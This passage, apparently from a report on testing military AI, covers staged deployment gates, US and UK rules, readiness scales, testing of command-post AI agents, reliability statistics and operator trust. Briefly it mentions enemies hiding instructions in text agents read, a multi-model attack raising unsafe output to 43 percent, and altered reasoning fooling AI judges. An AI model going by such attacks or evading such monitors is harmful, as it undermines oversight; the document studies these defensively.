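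| A result that should block the step | The software misses drones at dusk and nobody can explain why | The gunner consents to shooting planted friendly drones | The gunner misses vetoes when countdowns overlap | The gun goes on firing when the enemy jams the remote signal |

The commander should fix the limits before the tests start, or she'll be tempted to set them to fit the results. Srivastava requires this. If the results are consistent with a failure rate above the limit, he treats the claim as unresolved, and an unresolved claim about a serious harm rules out full deployment.

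Engineers often report technical performance in their own measures, such as the share of images the software labels correctly. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of how the Pentagon tests AI by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that these measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. A new version might label more images correctly but help the gunner less because the boxes it draws on the screen flicker. CNAS recommends that program offices, testers and operators revise the measures together, starting early in a program.

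No single kind of test can provide all the evidence in the table. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts at nine companies that work on self-driving vehicles. The experts use simulation to run large numbers of scenarios and dangerous ones, but they need real hardware to find delays and physical faults. Proving grounds add real sensors in controlled conditions, and public roads add situations that the simulation may not represent well. Song and colleagues conclude that these settings produce different evidence and can't replace one another. For the gun, a simulated raid can show how countdowns overlap, but testing how the software handles a wet lens requires a real camera in real rain.

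Evidence that a system can be stopped is easy to overrate because the stop button is visible. Srivastava grades safeguards on four levels: the safeguard exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have measured how well it works, and an independent party has verified those tests. A safeguard against a serious harm must reach at least the third level before anyone relies on it. He likewise gives human oversight credit only after testers have planted errors at a realistic workload and counted how many the person caught.

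Stopping can also do harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, points out that an immediate halt is dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. A gun that shuts down during a raid leaves the base open to attack, so it should switch to firing only with the gunner's consent if the gunner is still there.

Who produced the evidence also matters. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in industry and government. One, a telecoms architect, wants one AI system to write a program and another to write its guardrails, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only people testing their own code. Someone who has misunderstood the task will write a test with the same misunderstanding. If the gun's developers forgot about gliders, their test set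 probably has no gliders either.

### What the American and British rules ask

The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Testers have to verify that the hardware and software match their specification, and validate that the system meets its users' needs. They then have to run realistic developmental and operational tests against an enemy that adapts, and look for unanticipated behavior. The weapon should finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for instructions. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data. It makes sense to treat fast repair as part of safety, because the software is bound to meet new situations.

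The 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no pass marks. It leaves an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. That is understandable in a rule that covers everything from missiles to jammers, but it means a program can meet every requirement on paper with a weak argument unless someone examines the argument.

After the first round of operational testing, the directive still requires the department to collect data from the system and test later changes to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states, or conditions the system can be in. A new state calls for additional tests suited to it, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again. For example, an update might let the gun switch itself from firing on consent to firing unless vetoed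 whenever it counts more than three drones. Both modes already existed, but the switch between them is new, so the whole system may need retesting.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that select only equipment as targets and defend a base with people on it against sudden or massed attacks. So without a senior review, the gun could reach the stage of firing unless vetoed, where software first selects targets itself. It would need the review only for the stage where it fires alone. The testing rules and the legal review still apply at the exempt stages, but the commander can't count on the Pentagon to notice the overlapping countdowns.

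Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including command-post programs that only recommend targets, which the American directive does not clearly cover. Under it, teams are expected to deal with safety, law and ethics throughout a system's life, from planning through testing and use to retirement. Because the rules have to suit office software as well as weapons, a team building a gun would still have to work out for itself what evidence each gate needs.

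### Readiness scales

Armed forces already rate a technology's maturity by Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has proved itself in operations. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), Browne and Bailey, who work for the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A program can reach level 7 by demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment. A target recognizer might do that in clear weather and then fail in fog, or over jungle if it was trained mostly on desert.

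They propose five criteria, and a system would have to meet a minimum standard in each:

- *Alignment* means that the system stays within the commander's goals and the rules of engagement.
- *Justified confidence* means that test results, including results under stress, support trust in the system.
- *Governance* covers version control, monitoring, accountability and a way to shut the system down.
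- *Data readiness* asks whether the training and test data are accurate and varied enough for the mission.
- *Human readiness* asks whether users have the training and procedures to work with the system.

Much of this overlaps with the directive. The clearest addition is data readiness, since the directive covers testing and monitoring at length but has little on whether the training data suit the mission. Setting a separate minimum for each criterion also improves on a single level, because excellent test scores can't make up for an untrained crew. But Browne and Bailey don't say what most of the minimums should be. For example, they say a 5 percent error rate may or may not be tolerable, depending on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only gives advice. They also accept that testing may take thousands of simulated sorties and slow deployment.

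*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* offers a different scale for robots, from T0, where nothing supports trust in the system, to T5, where trust remains justified as the system undergoes controlled changes. Each grade applies only to a particular system, task, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. This avoids the worst fault of the older scale, that people quote a level as though it applied to the machine wherever it is used. But it also makes the grade less convenient. An official who hears that the gun is "T3" still has to ask in what conditions and on what evidence, so the grade saves little effort over reading the assurance case.

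### AI agents in the command post

The air-base gun is fairly easy to test because it has one camera, one radar and a short list of things it can do. Programs now entering command posts are much harder to test. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

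Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask how far current methods can support promises of that kind. They screened 26 documents, mostly on American, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices depend on, and argue that AI agents weaken all of them.

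| Testers assume that | But an AI agent may |
|---|---|
| Behavior falls into classes, so one sample can stand for many | Propose two similar troop moves, one harmless and one that leaves the main attack unprotected |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | Choose its own sources, and read text in which an enemy has hidden instructions |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Gain new connections when an ally's system joins |
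| Repeated runs come from one stable process | Give two staffs different plans from the same facts, because each step affects the next |
| Results stay current until someone declares a change | Carry memories from shift to shift, and so change while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | Reorder priorities, with no outward sign of whether it has used new intelligence or misread the commander |
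| Parts that work alone will work together | Combine three sound plans that assume different timetables |
| An operator can follow the system and stop it | Produce recommendations faster than officers can check them |

In each case the test results may be accurate, but the argument connecting them to use in the field fails, as it did with the gun's overlapping countdowns. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time from either of two AI models alone, but 43 percent of the time by combining them. The experiment didn't involve a command system, as they acknowledge, but it shows how badly separate tests of the parts can mislead.

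Memory may be the most awkward problem for phased fielding, because permission for a stage is tied to a version. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships and aircraft across changes of watch. It passes on its own inferences along with what the sensors observed, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. After a few weeks, its behavior depends on memories it didn't have when testers examined it, but the records show an unchanged system, so nothing prompts a retest. Wiping the memory every night would fix this but would also remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

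Richard and colleagues propose replacing the broad claim that such a system is safe with ten narrower claims. Three set limits: the agent has one stated role in one stated setting, evaluators can recognize a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine, and a separate check tests high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect. Three more deal with change and require that testers can tell real drift from ordinary variation, trace it to a cause, and get a correction to every part of the system in time to matter. The last four apply to groups of agents and require testers to examine the whole group, watch the messages between its members, trace errors as they spread, and find behavior that only the group produces.

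The methods behind these claims vary in maturity. Measuring ordinary variation is simple in principle. Testers run the same task many times from the same starting memory and record how much the steps differ. They can also plant an error in a message between two agents and see how far it travels. Using another AI model to judge an agent's work is riskier. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to explore and sort cases, but not to certify a system.

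Their argument is plausible, but they inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods. Nobody has yet measured those weaknesses in a command system. They worked from public documents, so classified programs may already have answers. They also leave the last assumption in the table largely unassessed, because judging whether a person can supervise an agent takes experiments on people. That is a large omission for anyone deciding at a gate. They conclude that, until criteria for good supervision exist, the promise of human oversight rests on the presence of an operator and not on evidence that the operator can intervene. On these terms, a commander could reasonably let an agent advise on one narrow task but would have much less reason to let it coordinate a campaign.

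### When a change should reopen a gate

Bosch and colleagues interviewed a consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for the energy industry. His customers imagined an operator pressing a button to send the vehicle on a mission. He broke that vision down into some 250 parts, each of which engineers had to take seriously. Engineers once extended the autonomy of a $5 million vehicle without first repeating the cycle of controlled tests. During a later run in a controlled environment, the vehicle passed its third obstacle, went off course and triggered its own kill switch. The consultant blamed the decision to bypass the tests, not the extra autonomy.

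This is one anonymous person's account of a civilian vehicle, and it doesn't identify the fault or show that the skipped tests would have found it. It is still useful because the change invalidated only some of the earlier evidence. The hull was as watertight as before, and the kill switch evidently worked, but the engineers no longer knew how the vehicle would steer around obstacles with its new autonomy.

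Srivastava offers a way to sort old evidence after a change. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of what it depends on and how closely. A major change invalidates closely dependent evidence, requires retesting for less dependent evidence, and calls for a quick review of the rest. Minor changes have milder effects, and a small patch prompts a review at most.

Suppose the gun's developers retrain its software on winter recordings. The count of wrong selections becomes invalid because it depends closely on the software. The gunner's record in the veto drills depends on the software less, but testers should repeat the drills because the new version may make errors that are harder to spot. The wiring of the veto button hardly depends on the software, and a technician can confirm in an afternoon that nobody has touched it. The gate reopens, but the crew doesn't have to repeat two months of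 work.

A new theatre can weaken the evidence as much as new software can. If the same gun moves to a desert airfield, its code stays the same, but the birds, the light, the friendly aircraft and the enemy's drones all change. The directive requires a new senior review of a previously approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. "Substantially" is hard to define in advance, so the commander would do well to list examples when she first opens the gate, such as a new airfield, a new season or a new type of friendly drone.

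Sometimes the evidence changes even though the system has not been modified. For example, another base running the same version might report that its gun fired at a glider. The commander's own gun is the same as before, but the report makes one of her sub-claims look doubtful, which is enough to reopen the gate.

Small updates are harder to handle. Each may be too minor to matter, but fifty together produce different software. Srivastava acknowledges that his rules don't account for this and suggests a limit on accumulated changes. An agent that learns from its memories changes even without an update. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of such a system as testers approved it and periodically feeding both versions the same live inputs. If the fielded system drifts too far from the copy, it must pass the gate again. Nobody yet knows how much drift should trigger this, and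 Srivastava's scheme is also untested. He is an independent researcher, and his worked example is an invented program that handles refunds.

All this retesting runs into the dilemma CSIS described, that approval can't keep pace with retraining. Part of the answer is to plan the evidence before the updates arrive. An architect of driver-assistance systems told Bosch and colleagues that he plans how to collect evidence across the next four or five software releases, because he can't prove everything about one release before the next replaces it. American medical regulators already use a plan that authorizes a limited range of later modifications in advance, which is close to Allen's proposal.

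Phasing also helps, because a gun that has lost the evidence for one stage may still have enough for the previous one. Under Srivastava's rules, evidence awaiting a retest can support the existing permission until a deadline but can't justify any new authority. If the evidence is invalid, the commander can return the gun, with the winter software installed, to firing only with the gunner's consent. The gun can then keep defending the base while the gunner's rejections provide the new count of wrong selections.

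## How much failure-free use proves

In the commander's assurance case, technicians pressed the veto button 300 times and the gun held its fire every time. That doesn't prove that the button always works. A button that fails once in a thousand presses would pass the same test about three times in four. The 300 presses do limit how often the button could plausibly fail, and a short calculation gives the limit.

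### The zero-failure test

Call the chance of failure on any one press p, and suppose that the presses are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance of n presses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly want 95 percent confidence that p is below some limit. They get it by making n large enough that a button exactly at the limit would pass no more than one time in twenty:

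(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 percent, n is 299, so the technicians pressed the button just often enough. For a limit of 0.1 percent, n is 2,995. Dividing three by the limit gives nearly the same answers.

If the button fails once, the technicians need a longer test to support the same claim. The chance of seeing at most one failure now has to be 5 percent or less:

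(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1 percent, this gives 473 presses. The technicians have to choose between the two tests before they start. Suppose they plan 299 presses, see a failure at press 200, and decide to carry on to 473 and allow one failure. A button with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from one in twenty to about one in thirteen.

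"95 percent confidence" describes the test, not the chance that this particular button is good. If twenty suppliers each submit a button that fails on 1 percent of presses, one of them will pass on average. A good button can also fail the test. One that fails on 0.2 percent of presses, a fifth of the limit, still fails the 299-press test almost half the time. Its makers will then be tempted, perhaps rightly, to explain the failure away.

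An event counts as a trial only if the failure could have happened during it. Suppose the software submitted 880 targets in a month and none was a friendly helicopter. The commander can't use 880 as n, because the software could make that mistake only when a helicopter was in view. If helicopters flew past 40 times, she can be 95 percent confident only that the software would submit fewer than about 7 percent of them. That rate would allow nearly three mistakes in the next 40 passes. In general, a record with no failures can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, an average of about three failures over the next period of equal length.

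Real programs often have even fewer trials. The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, and engineers changed its software throughout. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly with the same software, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 13 percent of flights go wrong. At the same confidence level, one successful missile launch, like the YFQ-44A's in July 2026, rules out only failure rates above 95 percent.

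### The size of the next step

At a gate, the commander mostly wants to know whether the next stage will pass without a failure. Bayesian inference can estimate the probability of that directly. It starts from a *prior*, the probabilities someone assigns before the test, and updates them using the results.

Suppose she starts with no idea how reliable the gun is and gives equal weight to every value of p from 0 to 1. This is a uniform prior. After n clean uses, the chance that the next m uses are also clean is

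∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If the next stage involves as much use as all the stages so far, m equals n and the chance is about one half. If it involves ten times as much, the chance is about one in eleven.

The step should therefore be measured in uses, because calendar time hides its size. If one gun has a clean year and the commander then fields fifty, the fifty will match that year's use in about a week. On this prior, they have an even chance of getting through that week without a failure, and about one chance in five of getting through a month. For the next stage to have a 95 percent chance of no failures, it can add only about a nineteenth of the use so far, which is 15 more uses after 300 clean ones.

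Splitting a large step into small ones doesn't make a failure less likely overall. If the gun goes from 300 uses to 600, the chance of no failure in the extra 300 is about one half, whether the commander allows them all at once or in twenty batches. Small steps help because she can stop after the first failure, before the other guns repeat it. A sensible way to limit a step is therefore by how many failures could happen before someone notices and stops the guns.

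It also makes sense to collect as many uses as possible in shadow operation, where a failure has minor consequences, though the log provides little evidence about parts of the job that only happen when the gun fires.

### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Testing would take impractically long when a system has to be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

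Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether fixing bugs during testing could make it practical to show that software meets the requirement. They used an experiment in which one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the program kept improving at that pace, its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

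In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rarer ones take programmers longer and longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only sure way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

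Cars are a useful civilian comparison because they cover enormous distances. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars did have fatal crashes, estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

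Despite these results, testing may still establish something useful about weapons. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because defeating an enemy calls for sophisticated technology, while avoiding accidents calls for simple designs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they later complained that even sympathetic readers took them to be claiming a universal numerical limit. They had only shown how much testing each claim takes, and left readers to judge whether that much testing was feasible.

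Whether the gun can be tested enough depends on the claim. A machine could press the veto button 2,995 times in a few days. But to show that the software picks fewer than one friendly helicopter in 100,000, the crew would need about 300,000 helicopter passes, which no airfield will supply. The 2011 article suggests that in such cases officials could set a less strict requirement early in a system's life and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. The commander would then state the risk she is taking instead of claiming that the tests had removed it.

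### Using what engineers knew beforehand

A uniform prior is too pessimistic for most engineered systems. It gives the same weight to a veto button failing on half its presses as to it failing on one in a thousand, and nobody who believed that about a button would install it. A more optimistic prior would permit larger steps, but the commander would have to justify its exact shape and probably couldn't.

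*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this problem by having the assessor state only the beliefs she can defend, then using the worst prior consistent with them. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies the method to the gradual deployment of self-driving vehicles. In the simplest version, the assessor supplies one number, P₀, her probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident.

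Let k be the amount of use in the next stage divided by the amount of clean use so far. If there is a fault, let x be the chance that it would have stayed hidden until now. The chance that the next stage is clean is then at least the smallest value, for any x between 0 and 1, of

[P₀ + (1 − P₀) x^(k+1)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) x]

Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that there is no fault, and the next stage involves five times as much use as before. The worst case is an x of about 0.7, which means a fault that had a 30 percent chance of causing a failure by now and has an 83 percent chance of causing one in the next stage. A fault that caused failures less often would be less likely to appear in the next stage, and one that caused them more often would probably have appeared already. Even in this worst case, the chance of no failures in the next stage is 94 percent, compared with about 17 percent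 under the uniform prior.

The last three columns below give the prior confidence that Bishop and colleagues calculate for different steps.

| Next stage's use, as a multiple of clean use so far | Chance of a clean stage with a uniform prior | P₀ needed for a 90% chance | P₀ needed for a 95% chance | P₀ needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 82% | 96% |
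| 5 | 17% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 9% | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 89% | 95% | 99% |

When the next stage is short compared with the use so far, a clean record supplies much of the confidence needed. An assessor who thinks a fault is as likely as not can still be 95 percent confident that a stage a fifth as long as the use so far will be free of failures. To be as confident about a stage a hundred times as long as the use so far, she needs to have been about 95 percent sure before the first use that the system had no fault, and the clean record adds almost nothing.

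The result therefore depends on where P₀ comes from. A high value is plausible for something simple, such as the circuit that connects the veto button to the trigger, but it makes no sense for the gun's target recognition, which picked ten wrong targets last month and so certainly has faults. Bishop and colleagues likewise doubt that anyone could be very confident that an ordinary self-driving car has no faults. The assessor can say instead that the failure rate is probably below some small bound, but then the method's prediction never gets better than that bound. If she starts with one failure in a thousand uses, the prediction will still be one in a thousand after a billion uses without a failure.

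Expert confidence has also been badly wrong before. Bishop and colleagues cite the Ariane 5's first control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket, and early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima, where assessments made before operation proved wrong.

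Someone already 90 percent sure that a self-driving car was a hundred times safer than required would still need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that it met the requirement. That is a quarter of RAND's figure, but the reduction comes entirely from the initial belief, which would itself be hard to justify.

### Fleets that grow

Bishop and colleagues use k to plan a fleet. They call the future use that a clean record supports the *confidence horizon*. With k equal to 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for two months without an accident has a horizon of ten more months. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the growing fleet uses up the horizon faster, and in calendar time it becomes

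(√(k + 1) − 1) × time since production began

So for the same k, a failure-free year supports about another year and a half instead of five. The horizon doesn't depend on the production rate if the rate stays constant, but a sudden increase shortens it. After five failure-free years of steady production, the horizon is about 7.2 years, and it drops to 4.5 if the manufacturer then quadruples production.

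In one of their examples, an operator runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, and the horizon falls to ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. Another example starts with a single test car. The decision-maker is 80 percent sure the car is safe and wants a 90 percent chance of avoiding accidents, which makes k equal to 3. One car in the first month supports three in the second, and the fleet can then grow to nine in the third. If the fleet stops growing there, the 13 vehicle-months of accident-free driving support 39 more, or 4.3 months for nine cars.

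A commander could plan the number of guns the same way, using gun-nights instead of vehicle-months. She would need to know in advance how to respond to a failure. In this model, one accident removes all the confidence because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign of trouble. It is too harsh later, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident if it runs long enough. They leave for further work the middle period, when there have been a few accidents but not enough to estimate a rate.

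### What war does to the assumptions

The calculations so far assume that the trials are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that the demands on it resemble future ones. Bishop and colleagues think these assumptions can hold for a truck in a mine. They are less likely to hold at an air base under attack.

#### Trials that aren't independent

Drones arrive in raids, and each raid may have its own weather, flight path and type of drone. If the gun handles 300 drones in ten raids of thirty without a wrong shot, and its performance depends mostly on those conditions, the commander has something closer to ten trials than 300. Her upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26 percent per raid instead of 1 percent per drone.

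*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets an assessor's calculation account for her doubts about whether the tests are independent. With enough tests, assuming independence can give the most optimistic answer consistent with her beliefs. Further clean tests can eventually lower her confidence, because a very long clean run may suggest that the tests all repeat the same easy case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that further clean tests can't undermine confidence in a system that may have no faults at all, such as a simple reactor protection system that an assessor is 70 percent sure is perfect. This exception could apply to the veto circuit but not to the target recognition.

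Pooling trials from different conditions causes a related problem. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that test cases for AI must include the important inputs in proportion to how often they will occur. Trials from a month of mostly clear days can't give a failure rate for a rainy autumn. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for self-driving vehicles, estimates a separate failure probability for each situation, which is more informative but requires more data. If the crew divides 1,000 clean trials equally among ten situations, each has 100, and the upper limit on the failure probability in each is about 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

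Poor records can mislead as well. A log might record that the software made a mistake without showing whether it missed a drone or targeted a heron. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. They also explain that some events are hard to label. If a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary, and someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

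#### Software that changes

Strictly, n goes back to zero when the software changes. But Bishop and colleagues let the assessor count the old version's failure-free use as the new version's if the developers can convincingly show that the change didn't make the system less safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) builds a similar "no-worse-than" assumption into conservative Bayesian inference and combines the old evidence with weighted evidence from after the change. Its example is a self-driving car that stays in one city as the seasons change.

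This could save a lot of testing, but the savings depend mostly on the assumption. Retraining the gun on winter recordings could make it better on average but worse at recognizing one kind of helicopter. The developers would then have to show that it was no worse at what the commander cares about, which for rare mistakes is as hard as showing the original claim. I expect the method to suit a small patch to the screen display much better than a retrained network.

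#### Many guns with one fault

Fifty guns produce trials fifty times as fast as one, but they all run the same software. If that software fails only in fog, the commander learns no more about that failure from fifty guns on one clear night than from one gun.

Shared faults also change what a failure rate means. Suppose a force has fifty guns, and each fails on one night in a hundred. If the guns fail independently, about one fails every other night, and commanders can plan for that. If a shared fault causes all the failures, every gun works on 99 nights in a hundred and all fifty fail on the remaining night. The average number of failures is the same, but the force could lose the base on the night all its guns fail.

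Buying software from a second supplier improves reliability less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs, probably including a white drone against a white sky, are hard for everyone.

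#### An enemy who adapts

Suppose the software fails against one paint pattern in a hundred. Tests with randomly chosen patterns will correctly estimate the failure rate at about 1 percent. But if the enemy discovers that pattern and paints every drone with it, the failure rate will rise to nearly 100 percent. A million more random tests would not have predicted this rise, because they would only have made the 1 percent estimate more precise.

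Nights without attacks also don't show how an air-defense gun handles threats it hasn't faced. A year without shooting down anything friendly is some evidence of how the gun handles friendly traffic and birds, but it is no evidence of how it handles decoys if none were sent.

The commander could instead let a mock enemy probe the gun, learn from the results and try again, and count that whole attempt as one trial. If ten attempts all failed, the upper limit on the mock enemy's chance of success would be 26 percent, and she would need 59 failed attempts to lower it to 5 percent. Few programs could run that many, and a real enemy may be cleverer than the mock one. So the mathematics of enlarging a stage is a fair guide to accidents in everyday use, but it can't establish how the gun will perform against a determined opponent. To judge that, she has to rely much more on understanding why the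 gun fails and how quickly someone can fix it.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run 2,995 raids overnight, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that fast computers had made very long tests practical. Such tests could solve most of these problems, but only if the test setup is realistic and the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. If the commander thinks there's a 10 percent chance that the simulator leaves out something that would make the gun fail, a million simulated raids without a failure can't remove that doubt.

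The crew can check the simulator by running live trials and repeating each one in simulation. The real failure rate can't be higher than the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the gun passes in simulation but fails in reality. After 59 matched trials without such a disagreement, the crew can be 95 percent confident that the second rate is below 5 percent. If they rely on counting alone, they need 299 live trials to show with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent, as many as they would need without a simulator.

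A simulator reduces the need for live trials only if there are other reasons to believe it, such as well-understood physics. Engineers can predict the path of a shell from a few measurements, so a handful of live firings may be enough to check that part of the simulator. Nobody has an equally good theory of how an enemy will behave or how a neural network will respond to a new kind of glare, so those parts need far more live evidence.

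Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving their absence. If the gun fires at a helicopter in one simulated raid, the crew can try to reproduce the failure on the range with a target drone. If it happens there too, the simulator has justified its cost. Testers looking for such failures will deliberately run many strange combinations, so the share of runs that fail isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, they'd have to weight each situation by how often it really occurs.

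The Pentagon is investing in shared facilities for this kind of work, including a Joint AI Test Infrastructure, according to Browne and Bailey. Before each live trial, whoever uses them should write down what the simulator predicts, including where the gun will fail, because it is easy to adjust a simulator to match a known result. If the gun fails on the range in a way the simulator didn't predict, the commander should stop relying on the simulated results for that situation until someone can explain the difference.

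## How operators come to trust a system the right amount

Knowing the software's exact error rate isn't enough for the commander to predict how well the gun will defend the base. As long as the gun only advises or fires on consent, the result also depends on the gunner. A gunner who approves everything passes on all the software's mistakes, and one who ignores the software gets no benefit from it.

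### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People use "trust" to mean an attitude, a behavior or a quality of the system. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reserve it for the attitude, which is roughly a person's belief that something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The behavior is reliance, such as shooting at what the software marks. The quality is trustworthiness, which depends on how often the software is right and in what conditions.

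In a raid, a gunner who distrusts the software may still approve everything it marks because there's no time to check. Another may trust it but seldom use it because the marks appear too slowly. A commander therefore can't learn from a questionnaire about trust how her gunners behave, and she can't judge how good the software is from either their answers or their behavior.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, described two ways reliance can go wrong. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, as when the gunner approves a heron as a target. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, which can also be deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but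 the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Calibrated trust avoids both errors, but getting the average right isn't enough. Suppose the software labels 100 objects as hostile or harmless and gets 90 right, 78 out of 80 by day and 12 out of 20 at dusk. A gunner who expects it to be right nine times in ten trusts it slightly too little by day and far too much at dusk. If the gunner instead accepts every label by day and ignores the software at dusk, getting 17 of those 20 right unaided, the total rises from 90 to 95. Lee and See use *resolution* to mean that trust changes as capability does, and *specificity* to mean that trust attaches to one function or moment instead of the whole system.

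They also write that people base their trust in a system on what it has done, how it works, and why its designers built it. Pilots eventually came to trust a safety system for fighter jets on all three grounds.

### A system that takes the controls

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Such crashes cause 75 percent of deaths in F-16s, according to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Earlier safety systems gave false alarms, and they only warned the pilot, so they couldn't help one who was unconscious.

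The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control when it predicts a crash. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it or switch it off.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the system's designers ranked three priorities: first, do no harm to the pilot or aircraft; second, stay out of the way of the mission; and third, prevent collisions. The ranking matters when these aims conflict. If the system pulled up earlier, it might prevent a few more crashes, but it would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and some of them would switch it off.

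To find out how late the automatic recovery system could act, the developers had pilots fly toward terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The developers used these flights to work out a *nuisance budget*, the time between the point when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but measuring it in time allowed a single equation to approximate the limit for different aircraft.

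The designers also gave pilots some warning. Two arrows, called chevrons, move toward each other on the display as a possible crash approaches, and meet when the system is about to act.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about the finished system. Its lack of false alarms increased their trust the most, followed by the reliability they had seen in tests. They also liked the chevrons and the way the system pulled up as they had learned to. But unlike pilots in ordinary squadrons, these pilots had watched the system work many times.

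#### What squadron pilots thought

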